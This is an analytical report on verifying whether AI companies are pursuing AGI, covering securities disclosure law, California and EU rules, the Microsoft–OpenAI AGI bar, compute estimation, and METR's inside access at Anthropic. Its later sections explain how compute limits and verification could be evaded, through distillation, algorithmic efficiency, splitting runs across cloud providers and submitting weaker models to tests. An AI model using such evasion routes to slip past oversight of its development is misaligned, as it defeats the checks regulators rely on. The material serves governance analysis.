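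OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. When it does, investors will be able to compare what the company tells them about AGI with its Charter. Its stock-market listing is now expected in 2027, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026).

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic filed for its own listing on 26 October 2026. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which could describe AGI or something much more modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a more specific aim in the October version. On his reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI would do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

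Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets it if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring more people would not count.

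Anthropic changed its prospectus twice in about two weeks. In October, it warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models rather than on what current models had shown. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

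This statement is not a declaration of AGI, because a system could double the pace of AI research and still be unable to run a warehouse or argue a case in court. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. However, a company that made this statement could hardly claim to be only improving a chatbot.

Anthropic calls the safety policy voluntary, and by 12 November Zinner had found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders learned of the decision because Anthropic was selling shares. They could not check it because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The outside evaluator METR saw internal data but could not publish some of the forecasts.

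### When a false statement to investors is illegal

The closest precedent for a false denial about AGI involves a merger. In 1977 and 1978, Basic, an American manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was talking to a buyer. When Basic announced the deal, shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a company's statement about an uncertain event is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

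Suppose Larkspur, the invented translation company, were publicly listed and worth $2 billion. If its managers privately saw a 5% chance that their research would produce a system worth $40 billion, the expected value would be $2 billion, as much as the whole company. A false denial would therefore probably be material, even though the project would probably fail.

The denial also has to be specific. Courts usually dismiss claims about vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We focus on practical AI" would almost certainly count as puffery, and a slogan like Cohere's "ROI over AGI" might too, but "We have no team working on general-purpose models" would not. Under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, investors must also prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. People who buy shares under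 a false prospectus can sue the company without proving either.

The tense of a denial can also matter. Since 1995, a "safe harbour" has protected many forward-looking statements, including management's plans for future products, from private lawsuits, though not from SEC cases. A listed company is protected if it gave meaningful warnings with the statement, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Some courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a speaker who knew the statement was false. "We do not plan to build AGI" might therefore qualify for protection, while "we are not building AGI" should not, because it describes the present. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it for its October prospectus.

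The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug companies. The court said an opinion can still be false if the speaker does not hold it. It can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

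Under this rule, Larkspur could sincerely say, "We believe our work will not lead to AGI," and be wrong without being liable. It would risk liability if its chief scientist had just told the board the opposite. The rule also gives some weight to Anthropic's decision about its threshold, because investors would reasonably assume that Anthropic had studied its own data first and would have grounds to sue if it had not.

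Saying nothing about AGI is much safer for a company than disavowing it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can use the main anti-fraud rule against a company for half-truths but not for pure silence. A company that never mentions AGI in its reports therefore usually has little to fear, even if it has an AGI laboratory. But if it describes its AI work as customer-service software and leaves out the laboratory, it has told a half-truth. Careful lawyers therefore have a reason to avoid disavowals.

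### Enforcement has mostly concerned exaggeration

The SEC has so far focused more on companies that overstate their use of AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used client data to choose investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and its executives, who had raised nearly $4 million partly through false claims about AI that traded automatically.

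Exaggeration is probably also the more common problem. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 company announcements about AI and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. Private lawsuits also focus on exaggeration. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, shareholders allege that Microsoft's leaders praised its AI products while the company was falling behind.

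Companies can also be held liable for understatement, as *Basic* showed. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case over the misuse of its users' data. The company had described misuse as something that might happen when it knew that misuse had already occurred. Anthropic avoided the same mistake on 2 November, when it replaced a statement that it "may not identify" an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one before.

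The SEC does not appear to have accused any company of hiding an AGI programme. Such a case would be difficult to bring, partly because investors who bought shares after a false denial might welcome news of the programme, leaving mainly those who had sold to complain. Prosecutors and investors would also have to establish what the company meant by "AGI", as in a perjury case. A denial that described particular projects or spending would be easier to prove false.

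Even the warnings that companies publish are a weak guide to their plans. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the warnings were generic. Risk factors are meant partly to shield companies from liability, as Wang (2026) noted in a Reuters report on SpaceX, so a company may warn about a technology it has no serious plan to build. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Anthropic's fear of those risks doesn't show how far it intends to go in developing AI.

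### What California asks developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

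Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This summary is the most useful item for checking a denial, because a company that denied having AGI while running a very capable unreleased model might have to mention that model in it. But the summary is about risk rather than AGI, and the law exempts it from public-records requests.

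Developers can black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 does not require a developer to state its long-term aims. The law would apply to Tolliver, the invented retailer, because training its product assistant took 2 × 10^26 operations. The assistant can do most desk work, but under "intended uses" Tolliver could truthfully write that it helps shoppers choose kettles. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million for making them. A false denial of AGI would break that rule only if it misled people about that risk, and a developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

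### What the EU asks developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and how much computing power its training took. This is the closest either law comes to requiring developers to disclose intent. But the documentation covers only one model, so a developer could complete it accurately by describing the training method without mentioning what it hopes later models will lead to.

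The AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the law presumes "systemic risk". Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission may hear about a powerful model before it exists. Developers of these models must also test them, manage the risks and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice give the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model.

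Most of this stays between the developer and the regulator, whose officials have to protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data, a list of the models with systemic risk, and any summaries of safety reports that developers publish. The Commission can fine a developer that gives it false information up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer's answers to the Commission are probably more reliable than its remarks at a conference.

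The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A company that never intended to sell its most capable model could therefore argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office for that model. A company secretly working towards AGI would be most likely to hide this sort of model.

### Disclosures that would make a denial checkable

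Several people have proposed broader disclosure. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about risks to the public. Strauss and colleagues would add AI to existing SEC reports, following a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report an important cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute has come closest to asking about intent directly, in a 2024 safety survey that companies did not have to answer. Some of the aims on Aguirre's list come from companies' answers to that survey.

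A mandatory question about intent would not help much if each company could define AGI for itself. A company that disavowed AGI should have to file its definition with its denial, and file any later change to it. OpenAI can apparently edit the definition in its Charter without notifying California, and a disavowal would be nearly worthless if the company could change its definition in the same way.

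The company would also need to report facts that do not depend on how it defines AGI. Tolliver could list every training run above a certain size, including runs for unreleased models, along with the runs planned for the next year and each model's best test results. It could also state how many people worked on general-purpose models and what that work cost. If Tolliver said it was building a shopping tool but spent most of its research budget on a model it never showed to shoppers, investors could ask about that spending.

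Because a company's intentions can change quickly, the four-day rule for reporting cyberattacks would be a better model than an annual report. A company that had said it was not building AGI would have to report promptly if its board approved a project inconsistent with that statement. Its chief executive could personally certify the statement, as chief executives already do for financial reports.

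Accountants can check spending and staff numbers, but they would need technical help to judge whether a list of training runs was complete. Companies would also object that the list would help their rivals. The SEC already lets them black out contract terms they consider confidential and immaterial, which is how the milestone in Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI stayed secret. A disclosure rule for AGI would have to specify which items a company could never black out, starting with the company's definition of AGI.

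## Can computing power show whether a company is pursuing AGI?

A company's list of its training runs is useful only if someone can check that the list is complete. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity and thousands of chips running for weeks, which are harder to hide than a company's goals. Many researchers and lawmakers would rather measure computing power, or compute, than ask companies what they intend to build. Microsoft and OpenAI tried both approaches. Their contract barred Microsoft from building AGI and, by one account, also limited the compute it could use to train a model.

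### Microsoft's promise not to build AGI

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. A Business Insider article reposted by Briefly attributes a bar "through 2030" to one unnamed person, which could mean a year longer. The companies' contract was due to expire in 2030, so the bar may simply have lasted as long as the contract.

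Accounts differ on what Microsoft was barred from doing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) says that Microsoft "had agreed not to pursue AGI", which would rule out any route to it. TechRepublic describes a narrower ban on developing AGI "using OpenAI's research", which would have left Microsoft free to build AGI from its own ideas. But its article later refers to an "earlier ban on doing so without OpenAI", which matches the broader account.

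The contract's wording should settle the matter, but public accounts of the bar do not quote it. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* gives only the 2019 contract's definition of AGI. The bar may also come from a later agreement, since Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023.

The best evidence for the broad version is the October 2025 announcement that ended the bar. OpenAI listed as one of the changes that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". A separate item dealt with AGI built using OpenAI's intellectual property. If the old bar had covered only work that used OpenAI's research, Microsoft would already have been free to pursue AGI independently, and the companies would have had no reason to list this as a change.

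Microsoft had also accepted a limit that did not depend on the meaning of "AGI". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the agreement capped the size of model Microsoft could train, measured by compute, but they do not give the figure. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told them.

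They describe the cap as a number of calculations per second but add that it roughly represents the total used in training. A limit per second restricts the size of the computer, so a company could still train a huge model by running a permitted computer for longer. A limit on the total would prevent this. Suleyman's complaint was about model size, so the cap was probably on the total.

### The thresholds that replaced the bar

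Since October 2025, compute thresholds have applied to Microsoft only if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, and only until OpenAI declares AGI. OpenAI gave no number, but said the thresholds were well above the "size of systems" that developers then used for leading models. That phrase could refer to the computers or to the total compute. It is also unclear whether the thresholds still apply under the companies' April 2026 agreement.

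To apply this rule, someone has to know both how much compute Microsoft used and whose ideas went into the model, and the second is much harder to establish. Microsoft's first large model after the bar ended, MAI-Base-1, breaks text into pieces with a tokenizer called o200k_base. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), credits the tokenizer to OpenAI. OpenAI has published it for anyone to use, so this is very unlikely to count as using OpenAI's property under the contract. Using a training method that an engineer had read about in OpenAI's confidential documents would be more serious, and a compute total would not show it.

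### What Microsoft built

While Microsoft was barred from pursuing AGI independently, it supplied OpenAI with computing power, refined OpenAI's models and developed only smaller models of its own (Storyboard18, *Microsoft gains AGI autonomy, ends OpenAI restriction*, 2025). Those smaller models could still take a lot of computing power to train. In August 2025, two months before the bar ended, Microsoft announced MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a cluster of newer GB200 chips (Dataconomy, 2025).

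In November 2025 Suleyman set up a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He wrote that Microsoft rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", though the team's goal was more ambitious than AGI. He expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips and published the details in June 2026. It trained the successor, MAI-Base-2, on about 16,000 of the same chips over 38 days in August and September. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the compute. He also said that Microsoft had been "set free".

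Microsoft's large models came after the bar ended, which is consistent with the company having taken the bar seriously. The timing also suggests that Microsoft had wanted to build such models all along, or at least had the people and chips ready. So the fact that a company kept a promise not to build AGI is not evidence that it didn't want to.

### How OpenAI could have caught a breach

OpenAI was badly placed to check. It trained its models largely in Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft could monitor OpenAI more easily than OpenAI could monitor Microsoft. Suleyman's comparison with GPT-5.6 drew on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. OpenAI's announcement of the October 2025 terms mentions no right to inspect Microsoft's training records, although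 the unpublished contract may contain one.

OpenAI could have watched for outward signs. Microsoft hired Suleyman and several researchers from his company, Inflection, in March 2024, while the bar applied, and later recruited from OpenAI. It also disclosed that it had used 15,000 H100s for MAI-1-preview. But OpenAI could not have told from the number of chips whether Microsoft had stayed under a cap without also knowing how long the training took. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would do about 4 × 10^24 operations in a week and 5 × 10^25 in 100 days.

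If OpenAI had suspected a breach, its best options would have been to find an employee willing to talk or to sue and demand the training records. The records could have proved that Microsoft exceeded the cap, but proving that it was building AGI would have been harder. A model halfway through training does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft could have said that it was developing a better assistant for Office.

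### Estimating training compute

An outsider who knows a model's size and how much data it learned from can estimate the compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for every token.

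Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25, or about 10^26, operations. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so the developer would need roughly 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

The estimate leaves out some of the computation and may be off by tens of per cent. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small model from a frontier one, but not to determine whether this model is above or below a limit of 10^26. If the model had been trained on 34 trillion tokens, the formula would put it above the limit.

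The calculation needs a further adjustment for many recent models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters in total but uses 34.7 billion for each token. It trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 1.9 × 10^26, nearly 28 times the correct figure.

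Microsoft has disclosed that it trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. GB200s can work faster than that, and in theory they could have reached 10^26. But MAI-Base-2 uses 80 billion parameters at a time, so by the formula it would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The full text collection for MAI-Base-1 was about 29 trillion tokens before any repetition, so the lower figure is much more plausible. An inspector could use the same cross-check to catch a developer whose stated chips, time and data were inconsistent.

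| Model | Chips | Estimated compute before later-stage training | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 29,000 for 100 days | 9.9 × 10^25 | Yes | Too close to tell |
| MAI-1-preview, under the bar | About 15,000 H100s, plus some GB200s | 5 × 10^25 if the H100s ran for 100 days | Depends on the time | Probably not |
| MAI-Base-1, after the bar | 8,192 GB200s | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
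| MAI-Base-2, after the bar | About 16,000 GB200s for 38 days | About 2 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |

### The legal thresholds

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category if it is capable enough. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its total.

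Lawmakers chose both thresholds to identify models that might deserve attention, not to mark AGI, and they accepted that they would need to revise them.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to a company's ambitions. Microsoft says that it wants superintelligence and that its model MAI-Base-2 rivals one of OpenAI's. Yet MAI-Base-2 probably falls below California's compute threshold, unless later-stage training adds several times as much compute as the first stage.

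### Checking a limit from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of detecting forbidden training or hidden data centres. Some, such as satellite images, power monitoring and customs records, work without the developer's cooperation. Others depend on inspections of data centres and chip factories, or on chips that report how they are used. Wasil and colleagues think each method can be evaded and recommend using several together.

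Chip records are a natural place to start because a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced chips. These companies know their customers, but they do not always know where the chips go next. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The worked example needs only 29,000 chips. Even a complete sales record would show who has the chips but not what they run on them.

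Power use is harder to hide at this scale. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 29,000 H100s would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Utilities would notice, and a satellite can photograph the cooling equipment. However, a data centre used to answer customers' questions can draw as much power as one used to train a model, so a company could explain its power use without admitting to any training.

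Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and look at how they are connected. Large training runs need very fast links between thousands of chips, while answering separate customer requests mostly does not. An inspection would give useful evidence of what the data centre can do, but would not show how it had been used.

Inspectors would need records they can trust. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run and later use them to show how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would only need to examine a small random sample of chips. If a developer used 29,000 of its million chips for a secret run, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

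*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the next step, checking that the records are genuine. The developer hands over its data, code and a series of saved versions of the model. The inspector repeats short stretches of the training and checks whether the results match. Repeating 1% of the worked example would take all 29,000 chips one day, so the amount of compute is manageable. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the inspector needs to see the training data and code, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. The method can also miss small additions to the data.

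Much of the equipment that would protect those secrets is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and interviews and whistleblower schemes. It concludes that governments could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technical layers still need substantial research and some have never been built or stress-tested. In 2025, researchers also proposed flexible hardware guarantees, which would go further by putting a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to enforce the rules, but these would not cover the millions of ordinary chips that companies already own.

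All of these methods depend on finding the computers. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues would therefore make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. It would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which would take 16 H100s about five years. MAI-Base-1, a fairly modest model by 2026 standards, used about seven times that much compute.

A company that wants to prove its denial has an easier task than two hostile states. It could let auditors compare its chip purchases with its electricity bills and training logs, then publish the result. Outsiders would still have to trust that it was not renting computers under another name.

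### How a company could get to AGI under a compute limit

The amount of compute needed to train a language model to a given level of ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take only 10^25 a little over two years later. A company that had promised to stay below 10^26 could therefore keep its promise and still build a much stronger model than the limit was meant to allow.

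Suleyman's claim is a recent example, if he is right. A limit on computing power set just low enough to cover OpenAI's base model would be four times too high to cover Microsoft's. But he relied on private tests of how well the models predict text, and Ehsan found no public benchmarks to support him. Efficiency figures also vary with the test. Microsoft's estimates of its advantage over a leading DeepSeek model ranged from four to 12 times, and Suleyman quoted 12.

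A developer can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes far less computing power than starting again. If the new model used 30 billion parameters at a time and learned from a trillion tokens of copied answers, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of the EU's threshold. The new model is usually worse than the original, but it may be much better than its compute total would suggest. This may be why the October 2025 terms limited Microsoft only when it used OpenAI's property. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Base-1 without distillation from other companies' models and tried to remove AI-written text from its data. An outsider could confirm that only by examining the data.

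Later-stage training complicates the count. After building MAI-Base-1, Microsoft used reinforcement learning to produce three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model. A contract would have to specify whether to add the three runs together and whether to count the computation used to generate practice answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with about six for training on one, but a model may generate many answers for each one it learns from.

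A company that rents its computers may own almost no chips. If it divided its experiments among ten cloud providers, each would see a medium-sized customer. A single large training run is harder to divide because its chips have to exchange results constantly, although developers have been getting better at training across distant sites. Cloud providers know how many chips each customer used and for how long, so a rule that made them pool those records would reveal more of the company's total computing use.

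### Limiting what a model can do instead

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that would avoid several of these problems. Frontier laboratories would report their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and agree on limits they would not pass until safety monitoring caught up. Because the limits would apply to perplexity rather than compute, improvements from better methods and copying would count in full.

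OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models, on a scale where lower is better. Suleyman replied within days with a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's model and said it was "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). He had made a stronger claim to his staff in October.

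Outsiders could not easily check these numbers. Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which Microsoft AI says most companies' public interfaces do not provide. Its June report therefore compared MAI-Base-1 only with models whose weights anyone can download. Perplexity also describes the base model, before reinforcement learning, so two companies with the same score could end up with very different products. As with any other test, a company that wanted to look less capable could submit a weaker version.

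### Large computers with narrow purposes

Large computing clusters can also wrongly suggest that a company is pursuing AGI. Tesla has large clusters in Texas that it says help its cars to drive and its robots to work. Someone who looked only at chips and electricity would have trouble distinguishing them from a language-model laboratory's clusters. Companies that recommend videos or choose advertisements also run enormous systems, which are not generally regarded as close to AGI.

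The EU and California avoid some false alarms by applying their thresholds only to general-purpose models, so a network that could do nothing but steer a car would not count. But someone has to decide which models are general-purpose, and a network that controls a household robot could be a hard case.

Training logs would help more than the compute total. Code made up almost 55% of the text in MAI-Base-1's main training run, and science and mathematics another 21%. A developer of driving software would mostly use video from cars. Scher's example of a treaty rule, which limits code to 5% of the training data, would rule out MAI-Base-1 but not the driving software. If Tolliver, the invented retailer, had trained its product assistant on the same mixture as MAI-Base-1, an auditor could reasonably ask why the assistant needed so much code, science and mathematics.

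Logs can also show that a company is planning something larger. Before training MAI-Base-1, Microsoft trained a "ladder" of smaller models, starting with one that used 365 million parameters at a time. It compared design choices at each size, fitted a curve to the results and kept the changes that seemed likely to help at larger scale. A company that does this repeatedly is working towards more capable general models, whatever it calls them. This does not quite prove that the company wants to build AGI, because better models are also commercially valuable.

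### Spending, hiring and chip purchases

Outsiders mostly have to rely on cruder signs. Total spending is the easiest to find and one of the least informative. Microsoft spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in its 2026 fiscal year, much of it on data centres that serve its cloud customers. If renting a GB200 cost $4 an hour, the 38-day run for MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $58 million, or 0.05% of that capital spending. Microsoft could have trained several such models without any visible change in its accounts.

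The same sum would be revealing if a small company spent it. A translation firm with revenue of $30 million would have to raise money to spend $58 million on a training run, and its investors would want to know why. Low spending is better evidence that a company is not pursuing AGI than high spending is that it is. If a company has never had access to more than a few hundred chips, it has almost certainly not trained a frontier model from scratch, although it could have copied or bought one.

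Hiring is better evidence of what a company could do than of what it is doing. When Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024, the company put him in charge of consumer products such as Copilot, and its contract with OpenAI kept his models small for another year and a half. Yet his arrival with a group of experienced researchers would have looked to most people like the start of an AGI laboratory. Job advertisements may be better evidence of intent than famous hires, because a company that recruits dozens of specialists in training models across tens of thousands of chips probably intends to train models at that scale.

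### Counting plutonium and judging germs

Nuclear safeguards work largely by accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a country could build a bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material in storage, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. They can determine that plutonium is missing without knowing why the country wants it.

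Compute would be harder to control this way than plutonium, even though chips are scarce, countable and made in few places. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A limit on compute would therefore have to be lowered regularly to keep the same meaning, and companies that had just bought chips would resist each reduction. Chips also have many more legitimate uses than plutonium, so finding 29,000 of them is not suspicious in itself.

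The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, takes the opposite approach. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so whether a country is breaking the treaty depends on why it is growing the bacteria. The convention has no inspection regime, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

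A company's denial that it is building AGI is closer to the case of biological weapons, because it usually concerns the purpose of the work. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that also made civilian medicines. Western governments had satellite pictures of some of the sites but could not be sure what they showed. Much of what they learned came from two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992.

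## What insiders and outside assessors can confirm

Pasechnik and Alibek knew what the Soviet laboratories were for because they had helped to run them. An AI company's employees may likewise know why it is training a model, and since autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside researchers work inside the company. Although neither company was trying to prove that it is not building AGI, the terms they set give a good idea of what people with access could confirm about a company that made that claim.

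### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether it kept its safety commitments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

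On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and gives compute and training as examples. An outsider checking a company's denial would most want those details.

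METR assesses risk at Anthropic and has not been asked to decide whether the company is building AGI. But Amodei's pledge covers commitments as well as risks, so if Anthropic promised not to train a certain kind of model, METR could reasonably check whether the company had kept its promise. A vaguer statement about the company's aims would be harder to fit into METR's role.

Employee-like access also helps an auditor check whether a company has disclosed everything relevant. An auditor who can browse the company's internal tools may come across a project that nobody mentioned and that the auditor would not have known to ask about. But employees don't see everything, and a company could restrict a secret project to a few trusted people.

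### What METR found

METR had already spent two months on an investigation at Anthropic when the company announced the new access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else they saw: records of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each kind of training, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Such forecasts are useful evidence of intent because they show what a company expects to build.

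Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. Their main statistical estimate, based on an index combining many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

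METR also found that Anthropic was less definite in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a private version of the report that METR read, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

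METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

METR made much the same comparison that a court would make in a case about a false denial, but without a lawsuit and within three months of the August report. This is the best evidence so far that access can expose a misleading corporate statement, although the difference between the two versions was fairly small.

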